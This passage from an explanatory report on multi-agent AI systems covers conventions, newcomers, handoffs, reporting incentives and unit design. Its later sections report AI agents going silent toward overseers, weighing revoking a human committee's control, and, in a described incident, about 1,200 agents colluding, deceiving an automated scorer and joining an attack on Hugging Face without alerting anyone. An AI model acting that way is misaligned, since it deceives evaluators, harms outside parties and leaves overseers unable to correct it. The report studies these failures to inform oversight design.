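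Groups didn't always settle on the word that agents preferred on their own. With one pair of words, single Llama agents favoured one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. A developer who tested a single agent, or groups of three, would have predicted the wrong result for larger groups.

These groups kept their position without having to refuse anyone or favour their members. If an orchestrator tries to correct a settled group by adding one agent at a time, each newcomer will meet the same large majority and will probably join it. Replacing many members at once would have a better chance of working. Giving the agents evidence instead of a count of opinions might also help, but the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment saw only the others' opinions, not their reasons.

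## Why trained teams work badly with newcomers

Even in a team that isn't biased against it, a newcomer can fail because it doesn't know the team's unwritten rules. Suppose that, over many tasks, the frontend and backend units on the ticket site have come to mark code "ready" only after the other unit has tried it. The orchestrator then adds a payments unit, which marks its code "ready" as soon as its own tests pass. The frontend unit builds on that code, and the order form breaks. This can happen even if the payments unit is the best programmer of the three.

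The rule about "ready" is a convention, meaning that it works because everyone involved follows it, and a different rule might have worked just as well.

### Ten levers and a stranger

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they pull the same lever, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

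In self-play, the usual training method, agents practise with the partners they will later work with. One pair might settle on the third lever and earn 1.0 every time, while another settles on the seventh. Cross-play tests agents with partners they didn't train with. If each agent settled at random on one of the nine 1.0 levers, two agents from different pairs match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one a stranger could pick out from the rules alone, and two agents that both choose it earn 0.9.

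Self-play won't lead a pair to the 0.9 lever, because partners who practise together can always score higher by agreeing on one of the other levers. Even if every stranger pulled the 0.9 lever, a pair would score higher on average by keeping its own lever, as long as it met strangers in fewer than one game in ten. A shared reward doesn't change this, since the private convention gives the pair its best result.

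### From 2.52 to 24.43 in Hanabi

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to play cards in the right order. In 2020, Hu and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

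Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, removes arbitrary conventions during training. Before each practice game, it separately shuffles each player's labels for things that the rules treat alike. In Hanabi these are the colours, so one player's red may be the other's blue. A code such as "red means discard" then fails, and the agents learn to rely on something else. In the lever game, other-play shuffles the nine equal levers but leaves the 0.9 lever in place, so the agents learn to pull that one. In Hanabi, other-play and extra training in predicting which cards were playable together raised the cross-play score to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 when playing with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

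The gap between self-play and cross-play scores has since almost closed for agents trained by the same method. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested agents trained with a reward for varied choices, which also discourages arbitrary conventions. These agents scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play, but averaged only 4.41 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows conventions human players have written down.

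Chirra and colleagues also had language models write programs to play the game. Each model had two hours to write, test and revise a program, which then played without the model's help.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play (2020) | 23.97 | 2.52 | Not tested |
| Other-play with prediction exercise (2020) | 24.06 | 22.07 | Not tested |
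| Self-play with reward for varied choices | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the players' conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |

The bot scores 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself, so a program whose author had read the conventions did almost as well as a regular partner.

Chirra and colleagues told the models to write programs that would work with strangers. When they instead asked for the best self-play score in a cooking game, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. More capable models can evidently produce better private conventions too, so developers have to ask for compatibility.

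### When the old members can't cope

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) write in *OvercookedV2* that a low cross-play score can come from poor play or unfamiliar situations as well as from clashing conventions. They studied Overcooked, a game in which agents cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen. If a human partner leaves plates on several counters, a trained agent may stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, even though it knows every step of the recipe.

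To separate the causes, Gessler and colleagues collected situations from games between agents from different training runs. They then started agents' practice games from those situations, but each agent still practised only with its own partners. The gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8 in one kitchen and from 104 to 44 in another. Agents from different runs never practised together, so they couldn't have agreed on conventions, and much of the gap must have come from situations they had never seen. A newcomer can therefore lower a team's result by doing something harmless that the existing members never learned to handle.

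Training with a fixed team can make an agent worse at working with others. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that an agent playing Overcooked scored 18.5 with its own team after training but 3.0 with ten unfamiliar partners. Its score with those partners had been 9.8 points higher before the training.

### Varied partners and ad hoc teamwork

Another remedy is to train an agent with a pool of different partners, so that it can't depend on the habits of any one of them. The choice of partners is critical. Suppose the pool for the lever game is nine self-play agents that each pull a different 1.0 lever. The learner will match one partner in nine whichever of those levers it pulls, and it will never earn anything from the 0.9 lever because no partner pulls it. Training with a population of agents didn't produce high cross-play scores when Hu and colleagues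 tried it in Hanabi. In six kitchens from a harder version of Overcooked, a method of this kind averaged between 1 and 46 points in cross-play, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged between 130 and 218.

Ad hoc teamwork leaves more of the coordination until the agents meet. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, compare it to a pick-up game of football, where a good player watches unfamiliar teammates and finds a useful role without having trained with them. In their approach, the designer first lists the kinds of team the agent might meet, then finds a good way to behave in each. During the task, the agent works out which kind of team it has joined.

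The payments unit could do this with the word "ready". Suppose it initially considers "tests pass" and "another unit has tried it" equally likely meanings. It expects a long wait before the "ready" mark 20% of the time under the first meaning and 90% under the second. After two long waits, the second meaning is about 20 times as likely as the first (0.81 to 0.04), so the unit can be about 95% confident in it. This works only if the true meaning is one of the meanings it considers.

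Language models can help with this inference. In *ReCollab*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) had a model classify an Overcooked partner from a short record of its behaviour. The agent adapted better when the model could also look up examples of earlier play. Partners can also fail to coordinate because one of them reasons too many steps ahead. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts how deeply it reasons about a partner to match how deeply the partner reasons about it.

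Stone and colleagues also proposed a test for newcomers. The tester replaces a random member of a competent team with a candidate and records the team's score, then repeats this with many teams and tasks. The test treats the remaining members as fixed, so it shows which candidate fits in best but not whether the team should have been easier to join.

### Whether a common language is enough

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested, with somewhat older models, whether agents need any of this when they share a language whose words already have meanings. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If Bob always guesses, the lamp is the better choice only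 if he has more than a 75% chance of reading it correctly.

Gemini 3 Pro used the lamp to mean "cat", GPT-5.2 used it to mean "dog", and each treated its own reading as the natural one. The models often wrote programs that relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat) in German. In a version of the lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff and another had a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Language had given the agents a second way to choose a lever, so they could fail to coordinate by choosing in different ways.

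Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions. Failure rates fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where the agents could have built a convention as they played, the rule made them keep choosing the safe option.

A newcomer that runs on the same model as the team may have less to learn, because large groups of agents running one model can settle on the same convention in every run, as in the naming game. But agents may overestimate how alike they are. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of 75%, even though the copies had no consistent code for the lamp.

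Agents that can message each other don't always coordinate well either. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could message each other while each built one feature of a program. The pairs succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent building both features. Agents sometimes broke commitments they had made to their partners.

Teams may also drift away from ordinary language. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) found that models developed a compact shorthand when the selection method favoured correct answers that used few tokens. An orchestrator that penalises its units for every token would create similar pressure, and a newcomer would have to learn any shorthand the team developed.

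### Replacing a member in the middle of a task

*TeamTR* tested replacement directly in a 2026 experiment that trained a team of three language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then replaced the smallest with a newer model of 8 billion. The team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18%, although the newcomer was larger than any of the old members. Adapting the newcomer beforehand to the team's protocol on 500 sample contexts largely prevented the drop.

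Written records might do the same job without training. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had another agent take over. Every successor got the same files, but some also got the first agent's full record or notes on its work. The records and notes reduced the median number of steps successors took by 20% to 59%. They improved success rates less. The full record raised them by 6 to 15 percentage points, while the gains from notes were too small to be statistically reliable for two of the three successor models.

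A record also contains its author's mistakes. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through coding tasks and measured how much of the stronger model's advantage over the weaker one remained:

| Successor | Model family | With files and full record | With files only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger model | Claude | 47% | 64% |
| Stronger model | GPT | 36% | 84% |
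| Weaker model | Claude | 50% | 28% |
| Weaker model | GPT | 79% | 53% |

The stronger models did better without the weaker models' records, probably because the records led them to repeat the weaker models' mistakes. The successor agents in KC and Budathoki's paper were closer in ability to the agent they replaced, which may be why records helped them.

A successor may fail to act on even a complete record. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on continuing unfinished work, such as an order whose delivery address had already been updated. With the full history, the best model met every requirement in only 57.9% of tasks. Summaries can also weaken requirements. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a condition an agent had to meet before acting could turn into a caveat that its successor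 noted and then ignored.

Teams leave some context out of their records. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent that joined human teams and treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative. It reported differences between drafts as contradictions and showed the team a poster whose author wasn't ready to share it. The human members knew which files were old or unfinished, but the folder didn't show this.

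A team can build its conventions into software as well as describe them to newcomers. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave new agents rules that an earlier team had developed, such as reviewing changes to a shared interface before merging them. The new agents' programs passed 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software that assigned and checked the work also applied them. On the ticket site, the repository could block code from being marked "ready" until another unit had run it, so the payments unit wouldn't need to know the convention.

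### Telling ignorance from exclusion

People often misjudge why a newcomer is struggling. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer had pairs of people act as small firms. In each firm, a manager described pictures for an employee to pick out, and the pair developed its own short names for them. When two firms merged, one manager had to direct both employees, and performance fell. The participants had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed the people from the other firm instead of the difference in the names they used. An orchestrator that relies on its units' complaints about a newcomer could make the same mistake.

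It is better to start with KC and Budathoki's method, which gives the newcomer the team's records and keeps everything else the same. If performance recovers, the newcomer probably lacked information. If it doesn't, the cause remains unclear, because the records may be incomplete or misleading. Since the agents are software, researchers can also run tests that would be impossible with people, such as copying a team member with its full context window and introducing the copy as a stranger.

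| Test | If the newcomer doesn't know the conventions | If members are keeping it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the newcomer the team's records | The result improves if the records cover the conventions | Members still ignore or refuse it |
| Introduce a copy of a member under a new name | The copy works normally | Members ignore or refuse the copy |
| Give the newcomer the name of the member it replaced | The result stays low | The result improves |
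| Make sure that members lose nothing by admitting it | The result stays low | Members become more willing, if they were protecting a gain |

Members would also refuse the copy if they had been instructed to accept work only from approved agents, so the observer should read the members' instructions first. Both causes can be present at once, for example if members understand that a newcomer needs an explanation and choose not to give one.

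The members may not be able to explain their conventions either, because a convention learned in training is stored in a model's weights and may never have been put into words. An observer can still work out the convention from the members' behaviour. Hu and colleagues had each of several Hanabi agents play 1,000 games with itself and counted which action followed each hint. From these counts, they found a hint that one agent used for "discard" and another read as "play".

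## How groups stop reporting to the level above

Members of a team may fail to tell the orchestrator about a convention because they have never put it into words. They may also keep quiet about things they could easily explain. Suppose the test unit on the ticket site discovers that the backend unit's code sometimes charges a customer twice. It might tell only the backend unit. The orchestrator would then combine the parts believing that payments work.

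### The price of a report

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; revised 1986) explains this kind of silence with a three-level hierarchy. An agent does the work, a supervisor sees how well the agent does it, and a principal relies on the supervisor's reports. On the ticket site, these would be the backend unit, the test unit and the orchestrator.

If the supervisor and the agent can't make deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The wage doesn't depend on the report, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. This stops working once the agent can secretly reward the supervisor for a favourable report.

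Suppose hiding the double charges is worth 10 to the backend unit, and 60% of any side payment reaches the test unit. The rest is lost, perhaps because the two have to conceal the payment. The backend unit would give up to 10 for the test unit's silence, so the test unit could receive up to 6. The orchestrator therefore has to offer the test unit at least 6 to report the charges.

These payments may cost the orchestrator less than it seems. If the test unit finds such a fault in a fifth of its reviews, the payments average 1.2 per review, and the orchestrator can lower the fixed wage by that amount. This assumes the test unit is indifferent to risk.

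If the whole side payment reached the test unit, the orchestrator would have to pay 10. The two units together would then lose nothing when the test unit reported a fault, because one would gain what the other lost. If they shared their gains, neither would have a reason to prevent faults. In Tirole's most extreme example, the principal sees only that the goods have arrived, and an engineer who checks them for defects is of no use to it.

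The orchestrator can also reduce how much the backend unit gains from silence. If a clean review were worth only 5 to the unit, the reward needed to obtain a report would fall to 3. Tirole suggests this is one reason organisations use weaker incentives than economic theory would otherwise recommend.

Another approach is to make favours harder to exchange. Tirole notes that these favours seldom involve money, which would be easy to use as evidence. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that French foremen had less trouble in their workshops because they sided with their workers. Such exchanges depend on long relationships, so Tirole expects organisations to move supervisors around and hire outside auditors, even though outsiders see less. He adds that this isn't a complete solution, because someone has to check the auditors too.

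### What can take the place of a bribe

Subagents may keep quiet for one another even without exchanging favours. If all three units on the ticket site earn the same reward, and a reported fault lowers it by 10, the test unit loses 10 by reporting instead of 6, even though nobody has offered it anything. It still has a reason to tell the backend unit about the fault, but not to tell the orchestrator.

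This problem arises only if the reward is higher when the fault stays hidden. If the reward also fell when customers later complained about a double charge, hiding the fault would lower the test unit's reward as much as any other unit's.

Shared dispositions can have a similar effect. Two units that run on the same model may find the same excuses convincing, or may both have learned in training to help other agents. Rotating supervisors wouldn't solve this, because a fresh copy of the test unit would have no favours to return but would have the same disposition as the old one. A supervisor running on a different model might help more.

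### Refusing without reporting

Zarov and colleagues tested whether agents they had trained on a collective reward would report problems to people outside their organisation. They ran each of three scenarios 30 times on versions of the model from each of ten stages of training.

In the takeover scenario, eight agents worked under a human committee and had the means to revoke its control. They could also petition the committee or raise a concern with an independent inspector-general. In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report on a product that could catch fire, and they could inform a regulator. In the cyberattack scenario, the agents had a task they couldn't solve, and other agents that were in on the experiment pressed them to attack a simulated model-hosting service to get credit for the task. The agents under pressure could alert the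 team in charge of the evaluation.

The agents almost always refused to do harm. None of the 2,400 agents in the takeover scenario revoked the committee's control, although 88% to 98% of them considered it at every stage. At least 99% of the engineers refused to sign, and no agent joined the attack. Their reporting changed much more:

| Scenario and measure | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 190 | Step 200 |
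| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takeover: runs with a concern sent to the inspector-general | 100% | 7% at most | 7% at most | 7% at most |
| Whistleblowing: engineers who informed the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 68% | 53% |
| Cyberattack: runs with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 0–3% | 0% | 0% |

In the takeover scenario, reporting had already fallen sharply by step 100, when agents reported the cyberattack in only 20% of runs. In the whistleblowing scenario, the difference in reporting between steps 50 and 200 could be due to chance.

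The takeover and cyberattack figures are the share of runs in which at least one agent reported, so the rate for individual agents must have been lower. If eight agents decide independently, and each has about a 0.9% chance of reporting, at least one will report in 7% of runs.

The agents usually still considered reporting. In their reasoning, they mentioned alerting the evaluation team in at least 97% of cyberattack runs up to step 180, but this fell to 70% by step 200. At step 170, one agent told its colleagues on their shared channel that the plan broke the rules and that it would not take part.

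### Why reporting may have fallen

Zarov and colleagues call this pattern organisational insularity. They suggest that the agents came to focus on their own group because training never rewarded them for reporting to an outsider, but they acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate this cause. The explanation is plausible, since the agents had a deadline and reporting to an outsider would have taken time away from the task.

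However, it doesn't easily explain the recovery in the whistleblowing scenario. The share of engineers who informed the regulator rose back to 68% between steps 170 and 190, even though training still offered no reward for outside reports.

Something other than the group may have caused the agents to stop reporting. Zarov and colleagues mention earlier research in which single agents also reported less when their tasks were more complex or when they had more alternatives to reporting. Reporting may also have been a weaker habit than refusing, and so more likely to fade during any long period of training on other tasks. In the takeover scenario, the agents may have seen nothing to report because nobody had taken control. That wouldn't explain why they didn't report the cyberattack, which other agents were openly urging them to join.

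The researchers changed the model behind those other agents from step 186, but reporting had almost disappeared by step 150, so the change can't explain the fall. Tirole's model doesn't fit well either, because the agents that refused to join had no wrongdoing of their own to hide.

Training a single agent on the same tasks would show whether the group mattered, as with the cooperation games. Training another organisation with a reward for outside reports would test the proposed explanation more directly. Zarov and colleagues plan to try such rewards.

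### Bystanders and whistleblowers

People also stay silent about problems they have noticed, especially when others could act. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom, then played a recording of what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported it before the recording ended. The share fell to 62% when they believed there was one other listener and to 31% when they believed there were four. Darley and Latané explained this as diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others might.

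If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting and decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is about 84%, almost the same as for someone listening alone. Diffusion of responsibility of this size couldn't explain why reports nearly vanished from the takeover scenario. The number of agents there also stayed at eight throughout training, so diffusion could have contributed to the decline only if training made each agent rely more on the others. Diffusion may still help explain why reporting recovered among the engineers, who each had to decide about their own signature and couldn't easily leave that to a colleague.

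Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, who study whistleblowing, distinguished in 1985 between recognising wrongdoing and deciding to report it. The decision depends partly on whether people know where to report and expect reporting to help. An agent whose colleagues had ignored its objections, as happened in the consultancy teams, might reasonably doubt that a report would help. Human whistleblowers also often fear losing their jobs, but a short-lived subagent has less reason to.

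### Twelve hundred agents and no report

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real group of agents that did not report its problems to anyone outside it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, was investigating the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat.

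About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They worked together to deceive the automated scorer they expected to judge their work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

Nobody had given these agents an orchestrator, but one emerged about ten hours after the main message board opened, when an agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board. The new coordinator began dividing up the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

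Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group. Some experiments could end an agent's run, and the coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers for these from among those with little budget left. One volunteer tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, but appears to have decided to go ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise. Many volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances of passing, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its own attempt because the risk to its task was too high.

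More than 50 agents joined the group within a few hours. Members shared their work with newcomers and sometimes warned them about mistakes that could spoil their chances. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

The group still served a narrow constituency, because its work was meant to improve the agents' scores even though it compromised OpenAI's test and Hugging Face's security. Its members had no reason to exclude anyone, because each newcomer brought more computing budget and the members didn't have to divide their gains, unlike the five agents that refused a sixth.

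Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Yet when METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, it found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one.

Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead. One asked its peers whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected on ethical grounds, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents could restrain one another, but they treated the group as the authority to consult. METR found that the agents often thought about evading automated checks but rarely about hiding from people, so a plan to hide information from people is not the most likely reason they didn't report their concerns.

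Zarov and colleagues based their scenarios on this incident, so some of the resemblance is deliberate. An important difference is that OpenAI's agents took part in the attack, while the agents in the scenarios refused.

METR's own investigation also shows how a supervisor can be too lenient without being bribed. METR used AI agents to read most of the transcripts. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and one reader didn't make clear that an agent had described its work deceptively. METR didn't catch any of the readers lying, but it couldn't rule this out. Their errors also make METR's counts less certain.

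### Paying for accurate reports

A separate reporting channel would let the test unit reach the orchestrator or a person without going through the backend unit. It would have helped the agents in the Hugging Face incident that saw no way to raise the alarm. But a channel isn't enough. Agents had one in all three of Zarov and colleagues' scenarios, and in two of them they largely stopped using it.

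Developers could also reward reports during training. They could plant faults in the tasks, so they know which reports are accurate, and give the whole organisation a bonus when any member reports a planted fault. If only the reporter received the bonus, agents would have a reason to hide their work from one another.

A bonus for reporting faults is hard to set without audits. If a group loses 10 for each fault it reports, a bonus below 10 leaves it better off hiding the fault, while a bonus above 10 lets it profit by creating faults and reporting them. Audits can solve this problem. Suppose an audit finds a fifth of the hidden faults and the group loses 30 for each one found, an average loss of 6 per hidden fault. With a bonus of 5, the group loses 5 for each fault it reports, so reporting is better than hiding, and having no fault is better than either.

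Rewards for reports can also produce false alarms. Suppose an agent gains 2 overall from an accurate report and loses 2 for a false one. It will report whenever it is more than 50% sure. If it loses 6 for a false report, it will report only when it is more than 75% sure. If it loses nothing, it will report on the slightest suspicion.

When investigators can't check every report, false reports can keep them from finding real faults. Suppose ten of 1,000 tasks contain a serious fault, and investigators have time to check 20 reports. If agents report every suspicion, they might flag nine of the faults and 50 sound tasks. Investigators who choose 20 of these 59 reports at random will find about three faults. If agents wait for better evidence, they might flag only seven faults and ten sound tasks, but investigators can check all 17 reports and find the seven faults. If investigators had time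 to check everything, it would be better for agents to report every suspicion, because investigators would then find nine faults.

A supervisor could also use its power to report as a threat. Tirole observes that a supervisor who can have a worker dismissed may resort to blackmail, and a test unit could threaten the backend unit with a false report. Requiring evidence makes this harder. If the test unit reports the double charge, it could attach a test that reproduces it, and the orchestrator could run the test itself. A report that other agents are planning an attack is harder to check, because they may not have done anything yet.

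## Where to draw unit boundaries and which rules to set across them

The test unit had to report the double charge because another unit had written the payment code. If one unit wrote that code, tested it and answered for customers' complaints, it would have its own reason to fix the fault. Where the developer draws the boundaries between units therefore partly determines how much a system depends on reports and audits.

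### Keeping closely linked jobs together

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem but only weakly across subsystems. His example is a building in which the walls between rooms insulate well but the partitions between cubicles within a room don't. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out. In the short run, a cubicle's temperature depends almost entirely on its own room.

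A developer can apply this to a task by counting the decisions that have to match between each pair of jobs. Suppose the ticket site involves six jobs:

| Pair of jobs | Decisions that must match |
| --- | --- |
| Seat reservation and card payment | 9 |
| Order form and seat reservation | 8 |
| Order form and card payment | 7 |
| Event pages and search | 6 |
| Event pages and photo gallery | 4 |
| Search and photo gallery | 2 |
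| Order form and event pages | 2 |
| Seat reservation and search | 1 |

If a frontend unit takes the order form, event pages and gallery, and a backend unit takes the rest, 23 of the 39 matching decisions cross the boundary. Only three cross it if the order form, reservations and payments go to a booking unit and the rest goes to a browsing unit. With this second split, the rule that no customer may pay for a seat someone else holds would concern only the booking unit. The orchestrator could also judge that unit by how many customers get a valid ticket, which is much closer to G than page speed is.

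*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines dependence between steps of an agent's work. A step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's context would make the later action noticeably worse. A dependency is a bridge if it is the only link between two parts of the work. The paper recommends handing work to a subagent only at a bridge, which is stricter than Simon's condition, which allowed several weak links.

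Splitting a task at a bridge also reduces rereading. If a task takes 100 steps and a single agent rereads everything before each step, it rereads 4,950 steps in total. Two agents that do 50 steps each reread 1,225 apiece. If the second agent also rereads one result from the first at each of its steps, that adds 50, for a total of 2,500. However, the orchestrator has to predict where the bridges will be, because the dependencies are fully known only once the work is done.

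### Dividing by function or by product

Frontend and backend units divide the work by function, while booking and browsing units divide it by product. In *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form* (2000), Eric Maskin, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu asked which form makes it easier to tell a good manager from a lucky one. Their answer depends on yardstick competition, in which a principal judges each unit against others that faced similar conditions.

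Suppose a company runs ticket sites for ten theatres and could have either one unit per theatre or one unit per function. Each unit's score varies with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons it can't control, such as failures at the payment provider. If the luck of two units has a correlation of ρ, the orchestrator can use one unit's score to estimate the other's luck, and the uncertainty that remains is

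10 × √(1 − ρ²)

Two theatre units use the same payment provider and serve similar customers, so ρ might be 0.9, which leaves an uncertainty of 4.4 points. A frontend unit and a backend unit have less in common, so ρ might be 0.2, which leaves 9.8 points and makes comparing them hardly better than not comparing them. If one unit's work became 5 points worse, the change would be much easier to spot among the theatre units.

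Maskin, Qian and Xu's preference for division by product depends on product units having more similar luck than functional units. They found that Chinese data supported this assumption, with regions standing in for products and industries for functions. The booking and browsing units of a single site wouldn't meet this condition, because they do different work. Dividing the site this way would still keep more decisions within one unit, so the two arguments for dividing by product don't always apply together.

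Dividing by product also repeats work, since ten theatre units would each write payment code. If the company rewards them for beating one another, a unit that finds a fault has a reason not to share the fix. An orchestrator can compare performance within a functional division by giving two subagents the same order, but this doubles the work. If both subagents run on the same model, they may also make the same mistake, which the comparison won't reveal.

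### What it costs to stay in touch

Matching decisions across a boundary takes time. Zarov and colleagues model this by assuming that each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of each one's working time. If all n agents are in contact with one another, each has n − 1 links, so the share of time spent on coordination is

c(n − 1)

A reporting tree, in which every agent except the top one reports to one superior, has only n − 1 links in total. Each link takes time from two agents, so the average share is

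2c(n − 1)/n

With nine agents and a c of 0.05, full contact takes 40% of working time and a tree takes about 9% on average. At 21 agents, full contact would leave no time for work, while a tree's average stays below 10% however many agents there are. Everyone therefore can't talk to everyone in a very large group, such as the one of around 10,000 simultaneous agents that produced OpenAI's final proof for the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow.

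The average doesn't show how the load is distributed. If eight agents report directly to a ninth, the top agent spends 40% of its time on coordination and the others spend 5% each. If the top agent instead has two deputies with three reports each, it spends 10% and each deputy spends 20%. The average is the same in both cases, so middle managers reduce the top agent's load without reducing the total.

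Zarov and colleagues measured coordination in long software builds and betting tasks near the end of training, counting the time agents spent on things like messages, shared documents and hiring. The share rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. They then chose the value of c that best fitted each formula:

| Agents, including the CEO | Measured share | Tree, c = 0.162 | Full contact, c = 0.048 |
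| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12% | 16% | 5% |
| 8 | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| 9 | 29% | 29% | 38% |

The tree formula fits much better, but only if work in the shared archive counts as coordination. The organisations weren't pure trees, since specialists in large teams spent about 12% of their time on one another and at most 3% on the CEO. Coordination seems to have levelled off because each specialist dealt with only a few colleagues. On average, a specialist gained about one new contact for every three teammates added, when full contact would have meant three.

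More coordination can help, because it prevents clashes and repeated work. In teams of five to eight specialists, the runs that earned the most reward for their task spent 15% to 20% of their time on coordination, while runs that spent almost none or more than 40% did worse than average. These differences were small and may partly reflect harder tasks both requiring more coordination and earning less.

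### Lead engineers and the risk of depending on them

Early in training, every specialist typically reported to the CEO. The CEO later began hiring lead engineers, whose share of all hires in 15 software-building tasks rose from about 1% to 11%. Nobody had told it to, although the training reward may have favoured runs with a lead engineer.

The lead became the hub of the team. Other specialists read its record 15 times as often as they read another colleague's, and it was the most-contacted agent in 78% of teams. It also did more building than managing. Leads made twice as many production calls (tool calls that do the task itself) as other specialists, and used only 6.5% of their calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. At that rate, a lead in a team of eight makes two of every nine production calls, so these figures don't mean that leads did most of the building.

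Zarov and colleagues compare this to the surgical team that Fred Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month*, where one programmer writes the central code and the others support that work. The organisations' opening plans also moved toward this structure. The share that gave each agent its own component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share with one code owner and separate testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%. This makes sense for tightly linked code under Simon's principle, because one agent makes the decisions that have to match.

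But having a lead also makes the orchestrator depend on what the lead knows and passes on. In teams with a lead, the orchestrating CEO read the lead's record 25 times as often as other specialists' records. It read those other records 89% less than it read the records of comparable specialists in teams without a lead. Leads took in about five times as much text from their teammates as they passed up to the CEO. If a specialist tells only the lead about a double charge and the lead considers it minor, the CEO is unlikely to find out. A lead that favours its own metric can also spread this preference to everyone who builds on its code.

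A second reporting line to the CEO reduces this risk. In one of the best organisations from late in training, which built a football management game, an independent tester worked directly with the CEO. In another team, a verifier recomputed the quality score of a colleague's design for an optical component and told the CEO that it was 0.00148, not 0.168 as claimed. The designer checked and found a bug in its own program. The share of organisations in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training. This share doesn't measure the quality of the reviews, though, and the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software teams mostly approved what they were given. A direct test would be to plant an error in the lead's code and record how often the CEO learns of it with and without an independent verifier.

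### Whether to delegate at all

A developer can avoid the problem by giving the task to one agent, because there are then no subagents to serve a narrow constituency. Whether this reduces performance depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. The agents in a team worked separately, worked under an orchestrator, messaged one another directly, or had both an orchestrator and direct messages.

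| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Change with an orchestrator and subagents | Change with the best kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
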